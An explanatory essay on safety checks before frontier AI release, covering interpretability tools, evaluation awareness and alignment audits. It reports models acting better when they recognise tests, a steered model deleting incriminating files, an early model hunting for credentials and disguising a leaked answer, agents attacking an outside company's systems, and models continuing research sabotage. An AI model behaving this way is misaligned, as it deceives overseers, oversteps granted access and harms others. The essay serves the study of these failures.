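# Safety checks before frontier AI deployment, and whether safety can be built in by design

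## How a frontier model is made and where safety checks enter

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability level of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. A single model can write software, discuss a medical case and operate a computer. These abilities also have dangerous uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A model can also go wrong without a malicious user, by taking actions its developer did not intend.

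A developer therefore has reason to check a model before releasing it to the public or using it internally. The developer can inspect the model's internals, test its behaviour, and secure the model and the places where it runs. These checks take time, and competition pushes developers to deploy sooner. An alternative, called "safety by design", is to make safety a requirement from the start of development. How much either approach can achieve depends a good deal on how developers build these models.

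### Learned behaviour

An ordinary computer program consists of instructions that people wrote, so an inspector can check each part of the code against the program's specification. A frontier model cannot be checked this way. It is a neural network, a set of connected units in layers, and each connection has a strength, or weight. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces a prediction. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network predicts well using internal patterns that nobody chose. In a network for images, for example, the early layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones to combine edges into faces, without any engineer assigning those functions.

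People write the training program, pick the data and define what counts as an error, but they have less control over the resulting behaviour. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are much less able than ordinary programmers to "design the specific behaviors" of their product, and are instead "sort of growing it".

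Some developers publish documents about how a model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, included a direct assessment of how well the model adhered to the constitution. But nobody can identify the weights that implement a given clause, so an inspector can check the model's behavior against the constitution but can't check how the model was built against it.

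Even complete openness about how a model was developed would not tell us what it will do in a new situation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six open models, is among the fullest public records of a large training run. The team released the training data, the code, the logs and 380 saved versions alongside the final weights, which number about 379 billion in the largest model. A reader can use this material to reconstruct how the weights came about and still not know how the model will behave in a situation it hasn't met before.

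### From data to release

Development starts with data. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data generated by the company. Software then removes duplicates and unwanted material, and a developer can use similar filters to remove texts that contain dangerous knowledge. In principle, the developer can inspect all the data at this stage, because people can read the documents and programs can search them, although trillions of words are too many for people to read in practice. The data are also easy to change, because training has not started. But there is no model to observe yet, so the developer has to guess which documents will matter.

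In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across the whole collection. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The K2 Team is not a leading company, so its largest model, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, gives only a rough idea of the scale. Because pretraining uses most of the computing power, the team first ran small experiments to settle its main choices, including the mix of data and the size of each adjustment to the weights.

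During training, developers save snapshots of the model. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps in a run of 450,000 steps, and a program checked the prediction error every half hour. When the error jumped, the team usually resumed from the latest snapshot. In 40 cases it went back further, but never by as much as 1% of the run. A mistake can therefore be undone with little lost work if somebody notices it at once. But the program checked only the prediction error, and a model can learn something dangerous while its predictions improve smoothly. A flaw in the data is harder to fix if it is found months later. The K2 Team switched to a new mixture of data after about 7 trillion tokens, but it continued from the existing weights. To be sure of removing what the model had learned from the earlier mixture, it would have had to start again.

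Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent, which carries out tasks using tools and with little supervision. The K2 Team first trained five copies of its model by reinforcement learning, each in one field, such as search or scientific reasoning. A copy attempted a task in a controlled setting, an automatic checker scored the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies in a few minutes, looked for remaining gaps, and trained the merged model on demonstrations to close them. The whole process took 13.3 days. Anthropic's post-training of Opus 4.6 included reinforcement learning on human and AI feedback to make the assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

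Behavioral tests become much more informative at this stage because the model now follows instructions and takes actions. Problems are also practical to correct, because developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and a bad round sets them back only days. The order of work still matters. The K2 Team evaluated its models throughout development to track progress and catch regressions, but its outline of the process puts the safety check at the end, alongside the work of making the finished model run efficiently.

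Next, the developer starts using the model internally, often well before any customer does. The model can already do harm at this stage, since it may be writing code and running commands on the company's own systems. Anthropic was concerned enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review, which examined whether the model pursued goals its developer did not intend, before opening an early version to widespread internal use on February 24, 2026. It was the first time Anthropic had done so. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment assessment, the review ran about a dozen assessments in parallel but missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Internal use can therefore provide valuable evidence, but it is risky because the company can't always reverse what the model has done, even if it withdraws access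 or trains the model further. Outsiders see little of this stage, which is one reason for the interest in regulating it.

By public release the weights are usually settled, but the developer can still easily change everything around them. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. These are after-the-fact safeguards, meaning that a developer adds them once the model's main capabilities exist. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can continue to tighten the safeguards after release. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

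### Three kinds of check

Interpretability methods are ways of inspecting a model's internals to learn what it represents and computes as it produces an output. They might expose a harmful tendency that the model's outputs don't show.

Behavioural testing shows what a model does when someone gives it a particular task in a particular setting. It requires no theory of how the network works, and it provides most of the evidence in a system card. The results cover only the situations the testers tried, so any claim about other situations is an inference.

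Security covers both who can access the model and what the model can access. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the weights of the K2 Team's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found provisions on weight security in eleven. Developers also need to limit what a model can reach from its test environment. VandeHei and Allen report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) classes both weight security and sandboxing, which means running a model inside a closed environment, as blocking interventions.

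A good result on one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Thieves can steal a well-behaved model and retrain it to be harmful. A perfectly secured model may still be one its users shouldn't trust. A model can also pass all its tests and still have internals that would alarm anyone able to read them, which is why developers want to both test models and examine their internals.

### The release decision for Claude Opus 4.6

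Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version then in force defined capability thresholds and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, so the central question was which level the model required.

Testing began during training and covered several snapshots of the model. Some had undergone broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The last snapshot was the candidate for release. Some snapshots were strongest in weapons-related science and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the highest score that any snapshot reached.

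Three internal teams, for biology, cybersecurity and "Takeoff Intel", evaluated the model's capabilities and wrote a report on their findings. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the report. Anthropic also consulted external experts on the final results. The report and the critique then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who together decided to release the model under AI Safety Level 3, based on the finding that it had not crossed the next thresholds for AI research or weapons.

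The evidence for that finding was weaker than the orderly procedure might suggest. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could rule this out for models that scored low enough on benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff, so the judgment rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with the supporting software available then or soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools. On biological weapons, experts in a trial got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor, but Anthropic still called the conclusion less clear than it would like. In cybersecurity, the model did so well on the company's existing tests that they could no longer measure further progress.

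Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle use that role to tamper with its own evaluation. The company judged the risk insignificant, partly because its standard training was unlikely to produce such aims and partly because it had found no evidence of them. The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it seems, because some of that evidence would have to come from the same evaluations.

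A new version of the policy, also from February 2026, has since replaced the safety-level decision with regular reports on the overall risk from all of the company's models. When a new model is significantly more capable, its system card now explains how it changes that risk. Anthropic noted in the Mythos Preview card that the assessment also informs whether and how to continue training. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made the formal decision when the model was essentially finished, and that decision concerned the conditions of its release.

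### What "safety by design" can mean

Proposals to move safety earlier use the phrase for quite different things.

Safety by design can mean making safety a condition for going ahead. A developer or regulator decides in advance what evidence a project must produce before training starts or continues, and work stops if the evidence is missing. Weak forms of this already exist. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies as they stood in December 2025, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. OpenAI's policy required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and safeguards during development for those with "Critical" capabilities, regardless of release plans. Such a rule affects whether a project goes ahead but doesn't change how the model is trained, and it works only as well as the checks that supply the evidence.

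Other proposals build safety into the data, the training procedure or the network's architecture. The simplest is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the data before pretraining. If this works, later safeguards have less to hold back. But the model is still a learned system, so its developer has to test whether the filter missed something or the model pieced the knowledge together from the remaining data.

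In the most demanding sense, safety by design means safety that has been mathematically proven. A test covers the inputs tried, whereas a proof can cover every input that meets its assumptions. But a proof requires an exact statement of what the system must never do and a description of the system precise enough to reason about. "Never divide by zero" is easier to state exactly than "never help a user harm someone", and a network of several hundred billion learned weights is hard to prove things about. Nobody has such a proof for the general behaviour of a frontier model.

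These approaches can be combined, but none implies another. A company may filter its data carefully and have no rule that would make it stop. A government may impose strict stopping rules on firms that continue to train models as before. A proof about the container in which a model runs would hold whether the model is safe or dangerous.

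## Inspecting a model's internals before release

Two models can give the same harmless answer for different reasons. One may have no tendency towards the behaviour the tester is worried about, while the other has detected signs that it is being tested. The numbers each model computed to produce its answer might reflect this difference. Anthropic first used tools for examining those numbers in a pre-release assessment in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has kept using them since.

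Most of the tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space. The point might shift one way when the text is in French and another way when it concerns fraud. A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and any single number in the list usually means little by itself.

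### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To build one for test recognition, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they announce a test, then runs the model on both and records the activations. The simplest probe is a vector v, the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. The score for a new activation x is the dot product v · x, and a high score suggests that the model is representing the situation as a test. Calculating the score adds almost no computation to running the model.

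However, researchers have to think of a concept before they can build a probe for it, and the probe may pick up other differences between the two sets of prompts. Anthropic built an evaluation-awareness probe this way for Claude Mythos Preview and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with another measure of evaluation awareness. Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes for detecting misuse performed poorly when inputs shifted from short to long. They developed designs that handled the shift better, and Google now runs such probes on versions of Gemini that the public uses.

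A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get a list of concepts without naming them in advance. It is a separate, small network that researchers train on a large number of activations from the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction and adds up the active ones to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. In the standard form, training minimises

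‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce x almost perfectly using combinations of features that mean nothing to a person. If λ is too high, the autoencoder discards information to keep the list of active features short.

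The features have numbers but no names, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, feature 1,016,802 promoted words like "fictional", so Anthropic labelled it "fictional content and entities". A language model wrote most of the other labels. Each label is a guess from examples, and the feature may also respond to things not among them. Some concepts never get a feature of their own, so if no "deception" feature activates on a transcript, that is weak evidence that the model was not representing deception.

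### Attribution graphs and activation oracles

Features show what a model is representing, but not which representations led to its answer. Researchers try to work that out for a single output by building an attribution graph. They run the model on one prompt, list the active features at each layer and token, and calculate how much each contributed to later features and to the chosen word. They then drop the weak links and try to interpret what remains.

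In one test from the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem when the right answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which, taken alone, suggested that the model might be lying, but the attribution graph pointed to a different cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that earlier result outweighed the tool's output when it wrote its report. The deception features became active just after the model gave the wrong report, and Anthropic concluded that the model had then registered the discrepancy as misleading.

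The method is slow and often fails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph explains only one output for one prompt, and researchers have to argue separately that the same mechanism operates elsewhere.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Activation Oracles* (2025). For Opus 4.6, Anthropic fine-tuned an early snapshot of the model to write a free-form, 256-token explanation of a single activation. Given the activation at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle described a children's rhyme that would probably continue with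 a rabbit.

The oracle's explanations are much easier to use than a list of features, and they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The oracle's explanations mentioned Russian from the first few words of the prompt, and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same point. The model had apparently guessed the user's native language and replied in it.

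But the oracle is itself a language model, and its explanations can be false. Anthropic, which now calls its version an "activation verbalizer", warned that it may fabricate details of the context. The company treats a concept as present only if the explanations mention it consistently, preferably at several tokens. This rule is sensible, but it won't help if the oracle makes the same error systematically, such as reporting a safety test in any dramatic story.

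### Comparing snapshots and steering

A developer can also examine how training changed a model's internals. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran the same prompts through an early post-training snapshot and the final model, decomposed both sets of activations with one sparse autoencoder, and ranked the features by how much their average strength changed. This narrows over a million features to a few dozen worth examining. The comparison works only if the autoencoder fits both snapshots about equally well, which Anthropic checked.

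A related method exaggerates the differences between what the older and newer models write. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Researchers take the newer model's logits and add α times the difference between the newer and older models' logits. Setting α to −1 gives the older model, 0 gives the newer one, and 1 gives a model whose logits differ from the older model's by twice as much. Behaviour too rare to show up in a normal sample may then become common enough to see. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the amplified model identified scenarios as tests more often and earlier in its response.

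Apart from the attribution graphs, all of this evidence is correlational. Steering tests causation by experiment. Researchers take a direction from a probe or a feature and add a multiple of it to the model's activations at every token. A positive multiple strengthens the concept the direction represents, and a negative one suppresses it. If this changes the model's behaviour and doing the same with random directions doesn't, the direction is probably involved in that behaviour.

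It is hard to choose how strongly to suppress or amplify a feature, because too small a change has no effect and too large a change produces gibberish. The results can also be hard to interpret. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also stopped the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggested that the feature encodes both the idea of the action and its bad connotations.

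### Suppressing the recognition of tests

The most important use of steering so far has been to check whether models behave well because they can tell they are being tested. Researchers can try to reduce a model's recognition of the test and see how it then behaves. The next section covers the problem this recognition poses for behavioural testing.

The Sonnet 4.5 team compared snapshots of the model on scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that strengthened most over post-training. Features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. So the model became more likely to represent the scenarios as unreal while its behaviour on them improved.

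Anthropic then suppressed fourteen directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The main test set was 100 synthetic "honeypots", scenarios in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit and apparently get away with it. As a control, the team suppressed ten random features at the same strength.

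| Test set | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention a test less often, but suppressing most of them either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5% or did not raise it. The random features produced no misaligned actions. In one scenario, company emails showed that a compliance scan was about to expose the assistant's own misconduct. The unsteered model refused to destroy the evidence. With one direction suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files without commenting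 on the decision.

These are small numbers, since 8% of 100 prompts is eight cases, and testing fourteen directions gave the team fourteen chances to find an effect. The steering may have removed the model's belief that the scenario was a test, or it may have damaged the model's reasoning so much that it took whatever action was available. A direction might also mix test recognition with ethical caution, although the sentences used for the contrast pairs did not mention good or bad behaviour. Anthropic also checked whether four of the features could predict which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot would be misaligned, and they did only slightly better than chance.

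Recognising tests probably accounted for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 seems to have been real. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing some of the directions made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own, and it never scored worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6 with four contrast directions. Only one had a sizeable effect in the simulated conversations, mainly by making the model more cooperative with misuse. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes stayed near zero. Anthropic also checked whether the model was hiding its abilities. Its scores on biology questions did not change when the company suppressed its recognition of tests.

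This result is less reassuring than it looks. The team used the activation oracle to check how often the model still recognized the blackmail scenario as a test after steering. The oracle generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens per response, and the team counted a response as aware if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. Steering had almost eliminated open mentions of a test, but by this measure unspoken recognition was still fairly common. The measure can overcount, since one invented explanation in 50 is enough. But if the count is roughly right, the model often still took the scenario for a test, so the near-zero blackmail rate is weak evidence of what it would do if it didn't.

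Anthropic got a similar result when it steered an early version of Mythos Preview with three new directions. The model showed moderately more misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, but still less than Opus 4.6 showed without steering.

### What the tools have contributed to releases

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was also using interpretability to monitor training. It chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, and regularly sampled transcripts from post-training. Software flagged a transcript if any of these features was stronger than in 99% of a reference set. Claude then clustered the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as fiction about a deceitful character. People read the most worrying ones.

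The method turned up problems that a check of the final result might miss. In one exercise, the model had to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active as it did so. This was a valid solution, but rewarding it could have taught the model that it was fine to get around a restriction it represented as a moral one. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way, but it did not use the features directly as a training signal. Penalising a feature in training may teach the model to represent the same thing differently, and the monitor would then stop working.

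The tools also helped the company interpret bad behaviour it already knew about. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which supports the view that the search was an honest mistake. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when it widened the margin.

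Finding out how the model came to behave like this was harder. Anthropic compared the pretrained and post-trained models and found that post-training had increased some bad behaviours, including cheating on tasks, but it struggled to trace the increases to particular internal changes. In several cases, it learned more by searching the training data for the commands and phrases involved.

The company also estimated how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. It ran the activation verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in simulated audits, after removing audits that openly referred to testing. About 83% of the turns showed no sign of recognition, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed signs of it, mostly unspoken. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, the rate of signs of recognition was 0.3%. The real work was mostly low-stakes, so some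 of the gap may come from the audits' more dramatic scenarios rather than from recognition of a test.

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded from interpretability evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was aware its occasional reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. For Mythos 5.2, in November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns rather than transcripts.

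In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objected that the Mythos 5.2 system card gave little idea of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because a reader who learns that test recognition influenced behaviour in 43% of transcripts needs to know the direction and size of that influence to decide how far to trust the audit. Steering experiments like those of 2025 were designed to estimate both.

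OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used the same tools somewhat differently. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI studied why a model trained to give bad advice in one narrow area can become malicious in others. Using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after such training, they found that a "toxic persona" feature had strengthened. Steering the model with this feature made the malicious behaviour more or less common. They were studying a model deliberately trained on bad advice, not checking a product. Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini product to detect users with harmful aims, so these probes provide no evidence about the model's own aims.

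No finding from Anthropic's tools appears to have stopped or delayed a release. Sonnet 4.5's safety level depended on capability tests. Anthropic saw more misaligned behaviour in some areas with Opus 4.6 but decided that none of it affected deployment. It did withhold Mythos Preview from general release, but because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. When it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in 2026, it cited incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The tools have had more influence earlier, by exposing faulty training exercises and unconvincing tests in time to fix them.

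### Tests with a planted flaw

Nobody knows what flaws a new frontier model has, so it is hard to tell how many these tools would catch. Some researchers have therefore planted flaws in models and asked others to find them.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this type, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models (the programs that score responses during training) would rate highly, even if users would dislike it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these quirks and hide that it was doing so. The model behaved normally most of the time, but it also exploited quirks that it knew only from the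 documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just a set of habits.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

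The exercise is real evidence that outside auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has, but much weaker evidence for interpretability. The losing team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the result doesn't show how much each would have helped. The training data also contained documents about the quirks the model was exploiting, and an accidental flaw would probably leave no such documents. The exercise covered only one model, with one planted objective.

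Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues addressed the last problem in *AuditBench* (2026). They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. To measure how much different tools helped, they had an AI agent investigate each model with different sets of them. Interpretability tools were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's outputs, especially those in which another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, because it failed to use that evidence. The way a behaviour was planted also mattered a great deal, with behaviours learned from documents being easier to find than those learned from demonstrations.

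Current interpretability tools may do relatively badly here because the agent used them poorly, and a better agent could change the ranking. But a developer with a week before release has to work with the investigators it has, and on this evidence it should not cut behavioural tests to make room for interpretability.

Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two of the tools more directly in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. Probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse, especially on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder on chat data only narrowed the gap. The team decided to give work on sparse autoencoders a lower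 priority.

The comparison somewhat favoured probes, because the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for, as in the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, where a ranking revealed the features for fictional content. Even so, the result is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders. If their features were a good inventory of what the model represents, a handful of them should have captured a concept as ordinary as harmful intent.

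### Why coverage does not scale

These tools can often explain a behaviour that somebody has already identified. Before a release, developers want the much stronger assurance that nothing dangerous remains undiscovered, but several obstacles make this difficult to get.

Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activations unexplained. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour, Tillman and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features had missed information that GPT-4 uses, and nobody knows whether it is harmless. It might well include a rare dangerous tendency, because the training objective barely rewards an autoencoder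 for devoting a feature to something that almost never occurs.

Bigger autoencoders help researchers find more of a model's features, but progress is slow. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active on a large sample of text. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They could check boroughs against a complete list, but no such list exists for the ways a model might be dangerous. The problem persisted two years later, when Mythos Preview deleted a test file it was not supposed to touch. The activation verbalizer's explanations referred to grading at about a tenth of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder had no matching feature. Anthropic suspected that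 its autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

Reviewing the features that do exist also takes a lot of time. A person who spent one minute on each of a million features, working 2,000 hours a year, would need more than eight years. Language models can label features much faster, but someone still has to decide which labels to believe, and in the Sonnet 4.5 assessment people corrected the ones that mattered most. Attribution graphs take even more work. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of pages. Automated investigators, like the one for Mythos 5.2, ease the shortage of people, but their judgements also need checking, particularly when the investigator is closely related to the model it is investigating.

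Much of the work also has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Autoencoders and oracles have carried over fairly well from one snapshot to another, but conclusions about behaviour may not carry over. The earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was much more sensitive to steering than the final model, and Anthropic found that the effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed over post-training. Anthropic studied the internals of various early versions of Mythos Preview, so its findings may not fully describe the version it gave to its partners. A company that waited for the final snapshot would have a more relevant analysis but much less time to act on it.

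The hardest obstacle is that researchers have no right answer to check against. An image classifier can be scored on pictures that people have labelled, but nobody can supply the true list of a frontier model's goals. Checking that two tools agree helps somewhat, although both may miss the same things. Researchers can also plant flaws and count how many the tools find, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, Anthropic saw no sign of features for deception or secrecy growing stronger over training, but noted that this did not rule out strategic deception.

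### How much to expect from interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the equivalent of a brain scan for AI, a check-up with a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that attackers could exploit. He argued that behavioural tests could not rule out such problems in systems that nobody understands, and that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was optimistic because of rapid recent progress, including sparse autoencoders, early attribution graphs and the exercise with the planted objective, but he conceded that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts inside even a modest model.

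Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on understanding model internals, replied a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thought the tools were valuable but did not expect them, or any other foreseeable method, to give high confidence that a powerful model was safe. The tools make errors that are hard to measure, and proving that something is absent requires understanding nearly the whole model. A capable deceptive model might also learn to disguise its internal states. Nanda was no more confident in behavioural testing. He advised treating interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, chosen so that they fail in different ways.

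Amodei and Nanda both think that inspecting a model's internals is worthwhile and that testing behaviour is not enough. They disagree about whether the unexplained part of a model will shrink enough for an inspection that finds no problems to be meaningful evidence of safety. Amodei's side can point out that the field is young and that AI agents may soon do most of the work. But more work would not by itself provide a correct answer to check findings against, and on this point Nanda's argument has held up better.

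In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. They now preferred to start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helped. One of their examples of useful work was Anthropic's attempt to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic produced an effect without a complete account of the model, using a direction obtained by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another.

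Anthropic's practice has moved some way in Nanda's direction, though the company has not announced that it is lowering its goals. Its assessments now rely heavily on the activation verbalizer, which Anthropic itself says is not a mechanistic method. The verbalizer summarises what an activation seems to be about without explaining how the model computed it. In its August 2026 risk report, with the target year about to begin, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It still can't say with confidence how common this recognition is, although it is one of the internal states the company has studied most closely.

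## Testing behaviour when failures are rare and models recognise tests

Researchers can read only part of what happens inside a model, so alignment assessments, which check for unintended goals and actions, still rely mainly on behavioural tests. But a serious failure may be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work.

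### How an alignment assessment works

Testers start with a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, simulates work at an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in this simulation and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They chose this setting because a misaligned research assistant could undermine the work that keeps later models safe.

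In a later round of testing, AISI found no case in which a model started sabotaging research unprompted. It also ran "continuation" tests, which begin with sabotage already under way and check whether the model continues it. Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These tests revealed a tendency that the unprompted tests missed, but the percentages don't estimate how often the models would sabotage ordinary work, which rarely begins with half-finished sabotage.

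People can't write enough scenarios by hand, so developers also use automated auditors. For Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, Anthropic ran about 2,600 audit sessions. In each, an investigator model probed Opus 4.8, typically by playing the user and inventing the emails, files and tool outputs it saw. Another model then read the transcript and scored it for behaviours such as deception or cooperation with misuse. There are too many transcripts for people to read them all, so they mostly read the ones that score badly.

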